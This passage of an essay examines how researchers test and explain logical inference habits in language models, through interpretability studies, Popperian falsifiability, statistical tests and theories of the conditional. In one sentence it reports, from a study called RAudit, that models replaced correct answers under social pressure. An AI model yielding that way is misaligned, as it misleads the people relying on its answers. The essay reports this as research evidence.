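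Kim and colleagues attribute this to beliefs the model acquired in training, which would help to explain why models favour believable conclusions. But the experiment can't distinguish a belief from a simple association between words. A model may favour "mortal" after "men" because the words often occur together, without representing the claim that men are mortal. A more direct test would be to weaken the heads that carry this information and see whether the model then favours believable conclusions less, much as Mai and colleagues reduced illusory patterns by changing features.

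### Arithmetic by many small rules

A circuit doesn't have to carry out a single procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four base models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models combine many small rules, most of which apply to a limited range of numbers. They found no sign of the column-by-column method taught in schools.

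One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the probability of numbers that end in 8, and a third does the same for numbers between 140 and 165. The correct answer, 158, is the only number that all three make more likely. If the third neuron fails to activate, 158, 168 and 178 are tied.

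Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's behaviour on arithmetic problems. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule, such as "the first number is even". Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applies, and by less on other problems. The model still solved some of the affected problems because other rules also support the correct answer.

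They measured sufficiency with this formula:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is the raw score of the correct answer divided by the highest raw score of any answer, so it is below 1 when a wrong answer scores higher than the correct one. "Nothing" means that every component is set to its average. The circuit for Llama 3 8B had a faithfulness of 0.96, which Nikankin and colleagues interpret as explaining 96% of the model's performance, but this doesn't mean that the circuit answers 96% of the problems correctly. If "nothing" scores 0.4 and the whole model scores 1, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 scores 0.976.

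Nikankin and colleagues also found and tested the circuit only on problems that the model solved. To study errors, they compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. Slightly more neurons had a matching rule on the problems the model got wrong, although the researchers had suspected that it lacked suitable rules for those problems. The matching neurons gave the correct answer a little less total support there than on the problems the model got right.

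If models handle logical inference much as they handle arithmetic, a bad inference may not begin in any single place. A model could have the right rules for an argument and still get it wrong because their combined support is too weak. This would also fit the finding that some models judge a pattern differently when only the names change. But nobody seems to have shown that the arithmetic results carry over to logic, and the evidence on errors comes from one small sample.

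### A verdict in one or two dimensions

*Logical subspace in LLMs*, the 2026 study by Kean and Boix-Adsera, gives a quite different picture. It uses 10,720 arguments built from modus ponens, modus tollens and the two related fallacies, and looks for the smallest part of a layer's activity that a model needs to judge them. The models tested were Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, with long reasoning switched off.

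A layer's activity at one token is a list of numbers, 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. A two-dimensional subspace summarises the list in two numbers, each a weighted sum of the originals. Kean and Boix-Adsera searched for the weights that best preserved the model's answers when they reset everything outside the subspace to its average. They then reset only the subspace.

In the middle layers, two dimensions were enough for Qwen and one was enough for Gemma. The table shows the average accuracy of the two models. Chance is 50%.

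| Arguments | Unchanged model | Only the subspace kept | Only the subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content in familiar sentence forms | 99% | 99% | 51% |
| Sentence forms not used in the search | 97% | 96% | 50% |
| Made-up words | 97% | 96% | 51% |

Removing the subspace barely changed performance on factual questions, word recall and multiplication, while keeping only the subspace reduced it to chance or below. The subspace therefore seems to be necessary and sufficient for these arguments, and fairly specific to them. The evidence was less clear for multi-step deductions about invented categories, because both changes affected them.

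Kean and Boix-Adsera describe this as evidence of specialised machinery for logic. But one number per token leaves little room for working out whether a conclusion follows, though it is plenty for storing a verdict already reached. In Qwen, a simple classifier could read the verdict from the model's activity almost perfectly by layer 21, one layer before the subspace in the table. The model may work out the verdict mostly in earlier layers, where it needed a larger subspace.

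The subspace might have held only the answer label, since the models had to answer "1" for valid and "2" for invalid. This was true of Qwen in the last layer tested. Removing the subspace there lowered Qwen's accuracy on two-option factual questions to 0% when the options were labelled 1 and 2, but had no effect when they were labelled A and B. In the middle layers, removing the subspace did little harm with either set of labels, so the subspace there must hold more than the label.

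The two models made hardly any mistakes on these arguments, so the study can't show where mistakes arise. The same method could locate the error in a pattern that a model usually gets wrong, such as inferring "it must be p, or it must be q" from "it must be p or q". If the middle layers already store the verdict "valid", the error arises before that point. If they store "invalid" but the model still answers "valid", something in the later layers overrides the verdict.

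### Detecting a wrong step from the inside

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) looked directly at wrong steps in solutions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote to three kinds of problem. They replaced each layer's block of neurons with a substitute that closely approximates it using a small number of features, many of them with a recognisable meaning. For each written step, they then graphed which features influenced one another and the next token.

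A classifier learned to predict whether the step was wrong, using the shape of this graph and how active its features were. The table shows the percentage chance that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | "And/or/not" expressions | Arithmetic | School word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And/or/not" expressions | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
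| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| School word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without a graph | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The graphs contain information about errors, especially in arithmetic. But a classifier trained on one kind of problem did badly on most of the others, and in two cases it did worse than chance. This counts against a single internal sign of bad reasoning shared by all subjects. Wrong steps in logic and in word problems seem to produce different patterns inside the model.

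False alarms would also limit the classifier's use. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would have to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in word problems. With the logical expressions, only 0.2% of the steps were wrong, so in 100,000 steps it would catch 190 of the 200 errors but also flag about 79,000 correct steps.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether entropy could identify wrong steps. It scored between 54 and 60 on the three kinds of problem, barely better than chance. The entropy spikes that Zhu and colleagues found in a smaller reasoning model may therefore be a poor guide to errors in other models, even if they are visible on average.

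In one case, Zhao and colleagues used the graph to correct an error. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the second 7. The graph showed that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active at that point. When the researchers set this feature to zero and let the model continue, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

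This is better evidence of a cause than the classifier's scores, because the intervention changed the answer. But it covers only two errors. Suppressing a multiplication feature would probably make the model less likely to multiply at all, even when it should. The feature was also in the last layer, so it may have passed on a mistake that began earlier. Zhao and colleagues could test the feature's role by suppressing it in correct steps, and by suppressing other equally active features in the incorrect ones.

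### Do circuits carry over to other models?

A circuit found in one model may not exist in another. Kim and colleagues looked for their circuit in several small base models. Llama 3.2 1B and the two larger Pythia models showed a similar flow of information and suppressed the repeated term at the same point in the prompt. Two Qwen 2.5 models suppressed it at the last token instead. The two smallest Pythia models had no stable mechanism. In the larger versions of GPT-2, more heads contributed and their roles were harder to separate.

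The largest of these models has about 1.5 billion parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions. Chan and colleagues list five studies of reasoning circuits, including the one on syllogisms, and all five used only base models. They object to applying such results to instruction-trained models, partly because they doubt that a base model's output is an attempt at a correct answer.

A little evidence suggests that circuits can survive further training. Kim and colleagues found that activity in a version of GPT-2 Medium trained on argumentative texts was almost indistinguishable from the original's. But that training also consisted of continuing text, which is much closer to a base model's first training than learning to answer questions is. The logical subspaces and the computational graphs come from models that follow instructions, but neither study checked whether the same structures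 were present before the models were trained to do so.

A direct test would compare a base model with its instruction-trained version. Researchers would find a circuit in the base model, then keep or remove the same components in the instruction-trained version and give both models the same arguments. They would also remove an equal number of randomly chosen components to check whether the effect was specific to the circuit. The arguments should include invalid ones that the model accepts, because a circuit that explains only correct answers can't show where a bad inference begins.

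Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model, affirmed the consequent in the middle of a long proof but rejected the same step when asked about it separately. A circuit found with the short question would probably not explain the error in the proof. To find the cause, a researcher would have to patch activity between two versions of the proof, one in which the model makes the mistake and one in which it doesn't.

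## Can a claim about a model's inference habit be falsified?

A researcher can try to refute a claim about a model's inference habit without looking inside the model. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that this openness to refutation separates science from other kinds of inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that his view rests on a difference between proving and refuting. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove.

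One rejection refutes the claim that a model always accepts affirming the consequent. Few researchers would claim this, because inference habits are tendencies. At temperature 1, even a model that strongly favours "yes" will sometimes answer "no". The claim that a model "tends to accept" the pattern is hard to falsify, because no particular set of answers clearly contradicts it.

Popper objected to psychoanalysis on similar grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells an example in which one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dives in to save a child. A psychoanalyst could explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, so neither could count against the theory. A claim about a model can be unfalsifiable in the same way. Suppose someone claims that a model accepts arguments with believable conclusions unless careful reasoning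 overrides the belief. Both acceptance and rejection fit this claim unless it also specifies when reasoning will override the belief.

A testable claim about a habit has to specify a rate, a range of prompts, and a model version with its settings. The range matters because a model's behaviour can change with the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always rejected the invalid pattern from the lottery example when the premises were about two people at a party, but only a little more than half the time when they were about one person's plans. The claim that it rejects the pattern at least 80% of the time is therefore true for the party prompts but false for the prompts about plans.

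### A claim that can fail

Suppose a researcher claims that one version of a model, answering directly at temperature 1, accepts modus tollens in at least 80% of everyday instances. A tester picks 20 independent instances at random and asks about each one once. If the true rate is exactly 80%, the probability of k acceptances is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k instances out of 20. Adding up the values from k = 0 to k = 11 gives 0.010. A model that fits the claim will therefore produce 11 or fewer acceptances at most about 1% of the time, and the tester can reasonably treat such a result as a refutation.

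The tester should choose this cut-off before seeing the answers. Detailed results are usually improbable, so pointing out afterwards that a result was improbable is not enough to falsify the claim. If the true rate is 80%, 20 acceptances out of 20 also has a probability of only about 1% (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012), yet that result is no evidence against a claim of "at least 80%". Mayo (2018), in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)*, makes the same objection to treating any improbable observation as a falsification.

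Surviving the test may mean very little. The table shows how often a model would fail it at each true rate of acceptance. The last column is for a larger test with a similar risk of refuting a true claim.

| True rate of acceptance | 11 or fewer out of 20 | 70 or fewer out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 1% |
| 70% | 11% | 54% |
| 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 50% | 75% | more than 99% |

If the true rate is 70%, the claim is false but will pass the smaller test about nine times out of ten. A test of twenty instances can refute a claim that is badly wrong, but passing it is only weak evidence for a claim.

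These figures assume that the instances are independent. Suppose the tester uses five wordings with four sets of names each, and the model's answer depends only on the wording. If the model has an 80% chance of accepting each wording, the probability that it accepts at most two of the five, and so gives 11 or fewer acceptances, is about 6%. That is almost six times the intended risk. Asking one question 20 times is even worse, because it tests only one instance.

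Testing many claims also produces some refutations by chance. Hasan and colleagues tested 377 combinations of pattern and model. If someone made a claim of this kind about each combination and the true rate were always exactly 80%, about four of the claims would fail at the 1% level. To guard against such accidents, Popper required a deviation that others can reproduce. If a second tester also finds 11 or fewer acceptances in 20 new instances, the probability of getting both results by chance is about 1 in 10,000.

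A prediction must also be able to turn out wrong, and this was not possible in 14 of the 23 cases that Thoria and colleagues used to support their two kinds of failure. Mayo quotes a rule from the committee that investigated Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who had invented data: a study must give facts that might refute its hypothesis at least as good a chance of emerging as facts that confirm it.

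### Testing a rival explanation with matched pairs

A claim about a model's inference habit can be right in every test about how often the model shows the pattern and still misdescribe the habit. In the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, many people judge that Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. A model that avoids this error may have a habit of judging conjunctions correctly, or it may just recognise the example.

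Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested explanations like this in *A Peek into Token Bias*. They used nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and newer models have since replaced all nine. They gave each model an original and an altered version of the same problem. In one experiment, the prompt contained the Linda problem as a worked example, and the alteration changed "Linda" to "Bob".

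Suppose a model answers 200 such pairs as follows:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original version right | 150 | 18 |
| Original version wrong | 5 | 27 |

The 177 pairs in which the model got both versions right or both wrong don't favour either version. If the alteration makes no difference, each of the other 23 pairs is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from an even one:

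(18 − 5)² / (18 + 5) = 169/23 ≈ 7.3.

The approximate probability of a value this large occurring by chance is about 0.007, and an exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.011. Either way, the alteration probably mattered, but the effect is modest, with accuracy falling from 84% to 77.5%.

Jiang and colleagues found that changing the name "Linda" to "Bob" made every model less accurate. Replacing a celebrity's name in the question itself with an unknown person's, such as "Taylor Swift" with "Lauren", made the models more accurate. Replacing "all" and "some" in syllogisms with phrases such as "a subset of" lowered the accuracy of most models, though not Llama 3 70B. They concluded that the models' successes depended mainly on superficial cues rather than genuine reasoning.

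The test can't establish that conclusion. Jiang and colleagues define a genuine reasoner as one whose accuracy doesn't change with the wording. A model that usually reasons correctly but is easily distracted would fail this test, as would most people, but a model that answered "no" to every syllogism would pass, because it would be right about both versions of a problem or wrong about both.

In one experiment, the alteration added the name of the fallacy or advice on how to avoid it, so an improvement shows only that such help is useful.

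For five of their six hypotheses, Jiang and colleagues said in advance which version of a problem would be harder, which made the hypotheses easier to refute. But they called the opposite result "invalid", although a large change in either direction would be evidence that the wording matters. Matched pairs are most useful for testing one specific rival explanation, such as that the model recognizes Linda, and much less useful for deciding whether a model reasons at all.

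### What does a failed prediction refute?

A researcher whose prediction fails can nearly always blame something other than the claim being tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis leads to a prediction only when combined with other assumptions. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge.

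Astronomers faced this problem when Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the prediction, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan does not exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit required Einstein's theory of gravity.

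Suppose the model in the earlier example accepts modus tollens in only 9 of 20 instances. The researcher might defend the claim by saying that the model misinterpreted the question, that the scoring program misread its answers, or that the company changed the model without announcing it. Such explanations are sometimes correct. Dragonevskiy's first measurements were wrong because of a single Cyrillic letter, and several strong models seem to have misinterpreted the question "Does it not follow that ...?".

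Scientific American's *The Idea That a Scientific Theory Can Be 'Falsified' Is a Myth* concludes that falsification can't work even in principle, and that scientists should go by the preponderance of evidence instead. This is too strong as a criticism of Popper, who accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough. He allowed scientists to save a theory by changing another assumption if the change led to new predictions that could fail. Proposing that Neptune existed met this condition because astronomers could calculate where to look for it.

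The same rule separates good excuses from bad ones in tests of models. If the wording misled the model, it should accept at least 80% of new instances that are worded more clearly. If the scoring program was at fault, reading the 20 answers will show it. But the excuse that the prompt "did not bring out the model's real reasoning" cannot be tested until someone proposes a better prompt. A tester can also prepare for such excuses by including very easy questions, such as whether "it is raining" follows from "it is raining and cold". If the model gets these right, it probably understood the task.

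Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a dispute over one such claim. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the results wrong and attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

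This is a good excuse by Popper's standard, because anyone with access to GPT-5.5 can give it the same puzzles. If GPT-5.5 solved them, that would not refute Apple's findings about the older models, because those findings are about specific versions. It also would not show that a training quirk had caused the collapse, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

### Finitely many answers fit many rules

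Even if a model has answered every question correctly, its answers don't establish which rule it follows. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this problem in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. If this person means addition by "plus", the answer to 68 + 57 should be 125. A sceptic suggests that the person has always meant "quus", which fits every answer so far because it gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

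Pointing out that the person would answer 125 if asked doesn't answer the sceptic. Nobody can add numbers of unlimited size, so the sceptic can redefine "quus" to differ from addition only for numbers too large for the person to handle.

A thousand correct judgments about modus tollens likewise fit many rules. The model may accept every instance, or every instance except those with "probably" in the conditional, or only instances in prompts of under 5,000 words. These alternatives are less far-fetched than "quus". Yalcin's marble example gives a good reason for the exception about "probably". The length limit resembles a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro made an error in a long proof but rejected the same error in a short question.

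A tester can't rule out every alternative rule, but can test a specific one on instances where it and the claimed rule give different answers. For the exception about "probably", 20 instances containing that word would be a good start. Alternatives that differ from the claimed rule only outside the stated range of prompts don't count against the claim, but they are a reason to run more tests before extending it to longer prompts or new subjects.

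Evidence from inside a model can narrow the choice further. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes an "addition module" in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, which the model also uses to reason about months and days. The researchers confirmed the module's role with causal experiments. If it processes large and small numbers the same way, there is some reason to expect the model to answer untested sums correctly.

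A claim about an inference habit only predicts what a model will answer, so it can be tested without settling what the model means by "if". Kripke's problem is about what a person means by "plus", and so about which answer would be correct. He rejected the reply that a machine's workings determine which function it computes, because real machines break down, and we can call an output a breakdown only if we already know what the machine is supposed to compute.

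### Can poor performance hide competence?

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A tired accountant may get 7 × 8 wrong without having forgotten how to multiply. Philosophers and psychologists have argued that models, too, may fail because of test conditions. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed nearly all of Andrieu and Sileo's problems when it had to answer directly but solved most of them when it could reason first.

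*RAudit* (2026) describes models that had a correct answer but replaced it under social pressure. An audit that did not use an answer key could sometimes recover the correct answer. In such cases, the failure does not reliably show what the model can do.

A defender could excuse any failure by claiming that the model has hidden competence. Here too, the defender should name the condition that caused the failure and predict that the model will succeed without it. *RAudit* found 51 problems about cause and effect on which none of the interventions worked for any model. The models kept reaching the same biased conclusions through reasoning that looked well organised. This is evidence against any competence that these interventions could have released. However, a mistake in the answer key could produce the same result, so the key's answers to those 51 problems are worth checking first.

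A model's success at solving mathematics problems may not show that it can judge solutions. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested this with reasoning models that solve such problems well. The researchers inserted trivial errors into the reasoning of solutions but kept the correct final answer, and the models often failed to reject them. Changing the models' internal representation of the final answer reversed many of their verdicts, which suggests that the correct answer was part of why they accepted the flawed solutions.

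Arkoudas and Batzoglou found the opposite weakness in models that wrote invalid proof steps but rejected the same steps when asked about them separately. A model can therefore be better or worse at writing arguments than at judging them, so a claim about an inference habit should specify which ability it covers.

A habit is something a model does, so a claim about a habit that fails a test can't be defended by showing what the model is able to do. If a model accepts affirming the consequent in nine out of ten direct answers but never after long reasoning, it has the habit when it answers directly. The distinction between competence and performance matters more for fixing the problem, because a model that already has the competence may only need more time to reason, while one that lacks it probably needs further training.

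### Do base models make inferences at all?

In November 2025, Chan and colleagues argued that tests of base models have a more basic problem, because a base model's output may not be an attempt at a correct answer. The model is trained only to produce likely continuations of a text, and even good textbooks contain wrong answers. After a question and the word "Answer:", a model might write "C" and then explain why C is a common mistake. A scoring program that reads only the "C" would record an error. Chan and colleagues found deliberate examples of bad reasoning in the public training data of the OLMo 2 models, including one about a common supply-and-demand mistake.

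They then imagine a model made of just two circuits, both of which researchers have found in real models. One, the name circuit, completes the sentence about John and Mary by dropping the repeated name and giving the other. The second, called an induction circuit, finds an earlier occurrence of the latest word and repeats what followed it. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, this circuit will continue the next "Harry" with "Potter".

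Suppose this model receives the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". "Ann" occurs twice, so the name circuit outputs "Sam". The words "made dinner" followed "Sam" earlier, so the induction circuit adds them. The completed text is an instance of modus ponens. The table shows all six of Chan and colleagues' examples.

| First premise | Second premise | The model's conclusion | Does it follow? |
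|---|---|---|---|
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. | Ann did not have lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Ann had lunch if and only if Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. | Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |
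| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. | Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |

The same two circuits produce all six conclusions, and neither is sensitive to whether a conclusion follows. Chan and colleagues infer that the first four are not evidence of logical reasoning. They also deny that the last two are fallacies, because a fallacy is a failed attempt at a valid conclusion and this model makes no such attempt. They argue that, for the same reason, we can't assume errors found in base models carry over to models trained to answer questions. They compare this to judging a tumour classifier by how well it guesses patients' gender. Any bias in its guesses would be weak evidence about a classifier trained to identify gender.

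Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to see whether real models behave like the imaginary one. They wrote 7,600 modus ponens prompts and 7,600 matching prompts for affirming the consequent. Most models completed most prompts of both kinds as the two circuits would.

The experiment measured only outputs, so it can't show that these circuits produced them. A model that treated "if" as "if and only if" would give the same answers to both kinds of prompt. Researchers could separate the two explanations with the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam did not make dinner. Therefore,". The circuits would produce "Ann had lunch", while a model that treated "if" as "if and only if" should produce "Ann did not have lunch".

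A few models did not fit the pattern. Gemma 3 1B usually gave the expected conclusion for modus ponens but not for affirming the consequent. Chan and colleagues found near misses in these outputs, such as "Ann had dinner" or a verb in the wrong tense. They conclude that the exceptions support their position too. Popper would have been wary of this, since both matches and mismatches now count in their favour. But their explanation leads to a new prediction, which they could test on the same data. If the models are mixing up tenses, they should miss the expected conclusion more often when the two verbs are in different tenses.

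The strongest reply to Chan and colleagues is that a training objective doesn't determine which mechanisms a model learns. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet people can reason. Predicting text may require some reasoning, because the next line of a correct proof has to follow from the earlier lines, and a model that can identify what follows will predict it better. Textbooks usually label the mistakes they contain, so distinguishing valid steps from invalid ones would also improve prediction. The comparison with the tumour classifier fails here because a patient's gender may be irrelevant to the classifier's task, while validity is often relevant to predicting what people write.

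The addition module in Llama 3.1 8B gives this reply some support, since it suggests that a language model can learn a general procedure and reuse it. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) similarly calls the contrast between statistics and rule-following far too generic to settle what language models can do in mathematics. Two simple circuits can produce Chan and colleagues' six conclusions, but this doesn't show that real base models have no better mechanism.

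In practice, however, a tester still can't tell whether a base model that writes "Ann had lunch" has made a bad inference or merely continued a pattern of words. Chan and colleagues accept that researchers can reduce this uncertainty by steering a base model to follow instructions, and that a base model's test scores can help predict how well it will do after further training. The uncertainty doesn't affect a claim that is only about outputs, such as that a certain base model completes at least 80% of these prompts with "Ann had lunch".

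Some developers include questions with correct answers in a base model's training data, which makes the distinction between base models and models trained to follow instructions less clear. Chan and colleagues reply that the rest of the data still contains bad reasoning, whereas later training is designed to favor good answers. This is a difference of degree, so their warning probably applies more to some base models than to others.

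### Can other researchers check the claim?

A precise claim is of little use if nobody else can test it. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that this is the case for many reports of language models making scientific discoveries or reasoning at a human level. Mossel has several complaints:

- Nobody outside the company can search the training data, so a supposed discovery may already have been there, perhaps in another language.
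- Companies keep updating their models, so even the original researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment.
- Reports usually leave out the full conversation with the model, which may have included important hints.
- Researchers rarely report failed attempts, or what the same people could have achieved without the model.

As a remedy, Mossel wants researchers to publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model itself and the complete transcript.

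Two practices already address some of these complaints. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. Some mathematical results come with proofs written in a language such as Lean, so a computer can check each step.

| Complaint | Fixed open-weight model | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| The training data can't be searched | Solved only if the data are public too | Not solved |
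| The model keeps changing | Solved | The proof can still be checked |
| The transcript is missing | Not solved, but others can try their own prompts | Not solved |
| Failed attempts go unreported | Others can measure the failure rate themselves | Not solved |
| There is no comparison with people working alone | Not solved | Not solved |

A machine-checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but not who or what deserves the credit. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought but not the original. Without the original, mathematicians can still judge the proof, but not fully how the model found it. Mossel's worry about the training data applies less here, because someone would probably have noticed a published solution to such a well-known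 problem.

Popper's standard also does not suit claims about what a model *can* do very well. One genuine case would prove that a model can solve an open problem, but no number of failures would refute it. Failed attempts are evidence about how often the model succeeds. Mossel's demand for searchable training data would be too strict as a general rule, since psychologists run good experiments on people without knowing everything those people have read.

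To test a claim about an inference habit, other researchers need the exact model, the prompts, the settings and every answer, including those that went against the claim. They don't need the training data if they write new instances, though searching it could help explain where the habit came from. The model is the hardest of these to secure. Anyone who has kept a copy of Mistral 7B can still repeat the tests that Holliday and colleagues ran on it in 2024. Once a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can reanalyse the saved answers but can't test the model on new instances.

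## How does a model's behaviour differ from a theory that a community holds?

Popper wrote about theories, which scientists state, defend with reasons and sometimes give up. A model's inference habit differs because nobody has written it down, so observers have to infer it from the model's answers. If a colleague shows a logician a counterexample to a rule, the logician can withdraw the rule, restrict it or argue that the counterexample fails, and others can judge the reply. A model may also accept the counterexample, but its parameters stay the same, so it may make the same bad inference in the next conversation. Developers usually have to train the model again to change the habit.

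The contrast is only partial, because communities have unspoken habits too. Most English speakers would reject the inference about the soaked match without having any theory of "if". Models can also state theories, and they sometimes apply one explicitly in their written reasoning. A tester therefore has to decide whether to compare a model's answers with what logicians teach, what ordinary speakers accept, or what the model itself states, since these comparisons can give opposite results.

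### Every answer key relies on a theory

Logic textbooks teach that "if p, then q" is false when p is true and q is false, and true in every other case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on conditionals calls this the first theory of "if" that students learn, and there is a good argument for it. If the truth of a conditional depends only on whether its two parts are true, there are 16 possible theories, one for each way of assigning "true" or "false" to the four combinations of true and false parts. According to the entry, only this one is a serious candidate.

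On the textbook theory, "if p, then q" means "not p, or q", which makes two disputed patterns valid:

- Contraposition goes from "if p, then q" to "if not q, then not p". The premise means "not p, or q" and the conclusion means "q, or not p", which is the same claim.
- Adding a condition goes from "if p, then q" to "if p and r, then q". If the premise is true because p is false, then "p and r" is false as well. If it is true because q is true, q is still true in the conclusion.

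On a drizzly day, it may be true that if it is raining, it is not raining hard. Contraposition then gives the absurd conclusion that if it is raining hard, it is not raining. Adding a condition can also lead to a false conclusion, as when we infer from "if this dry match is struck, it will light" that "if this match is soaked and then struck, it will light."

Holliday and colleagues found that the models they tested in 2024 largely rejected both patterns, as people do. Those answers are wrong according to the textbook theory. Holliday and colleagues mention that a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues used this theory as one of its standards of correct reasoning.

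They also give an example about a fair coin that shows why most theorists reject the textbook theory for ordinary English. Suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone will flip the coin. On the textbook theory, "if someone flips the coin, it will land heads" is true whenever nobody flips it (90%) and also when someone flips it and gets heads (5%), so its probability is 95%, whereas people asked about the coin would say 50%.

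The theory still has defenders. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues that it captures a legitimate use of "if", in which we report a pattern without claiming a cause, as in "If the barometer needle falls, there will be a storm." But someone who makes this claim has many occasions in mind, and the defence less clearly applies to a single coin flip.

On the most popular rival theory, "if p, then q" is true when q is true in every relevant possibility where p is true. When we talk about striking a match, the relevant possibilities are ones where the match is dry, so the conditional doesn't cover soaked matches. The models' answers fit this theory, but they don't show that the models follow it. A model could reject the argument about the match just because it has learned that wet matches don't light.

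Everyday uses of "if" also complicate an answer key. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses sentences such as "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. Contraposition would give "If there is no pizza in the oven, John is not hungry".

Listeners also often take "if" to mean "if and only if". A child who hears "if you finish your homework, you can watch television" will conclude that unfinished homework means no television. On a logic test, this inference would count as the error of denying the antecedent, but the child has probably understood the parent correctly.

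### A counterexample to modus ponens

The 2024 models' answers differed from people's on a pattern that looks like modus ponens but has a second "if" inside the first premise. In the example from Holliday and colleagues, three basketball teams are left in a tournament. The Lakers are far ahead and the Celtics are very unlikely to win. Suppose the Lakers have a 75% chance of winning, the Warriors 20% and the Celtics 5%.

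1. If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. (certain, because only three teams are left)
2. The Warriors won't win. (80% likely)
3. Therefore, if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.

The Lakers fail to win in 25% of cases and the Celtics win in 5%, so the conclusion, "if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will", is only 20% likely (5/25). On the textbook theory, however, the conclusion means "the Lakers or the Celtics will win", which is 80% likely, so the inference does not fail.

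Holliday and colleagues asked the models whether the conclusion must be likely when the first premise is certain and the second is likely. The models that had done best on the other patterns all answered yes when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning first helped a good deal, but most of these models still accepted the inference surprisingly often.

The pattern comes from McGee's *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (1985), whose main example was the 1980 US presidential election. McGee concluded that modus ponens is not strictly valid for the English "if" and blamed logicians for an "overly hasty generalization", because they had looked at many conditionals but almost never at ones that contained another conditional. McGee advised checking a rule of logic on instances that are diverse as well as numerous. Holliday and colleagues suggest much the same explanation for the models,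 so the models and the logicians may have made the same mistake.

Logicians could not simply add an exception to modus ponens, because McGee also proved that it conflicts with another plausible rule. This rule, called exportation, leads from "if A and B, then C" to "if A, then if B, then C". The proof is short:

1. Suppose that "not p, or q" is true.
2. "Not p, or q" and p together imply q. So it is a matter of logic that if "not p, or q" and p are both true, then q is true.
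3. By exportation, if "not p, or q" is true, then if p, then q.
4. By modus ponens, from lines 1 and 3, if p, then q.

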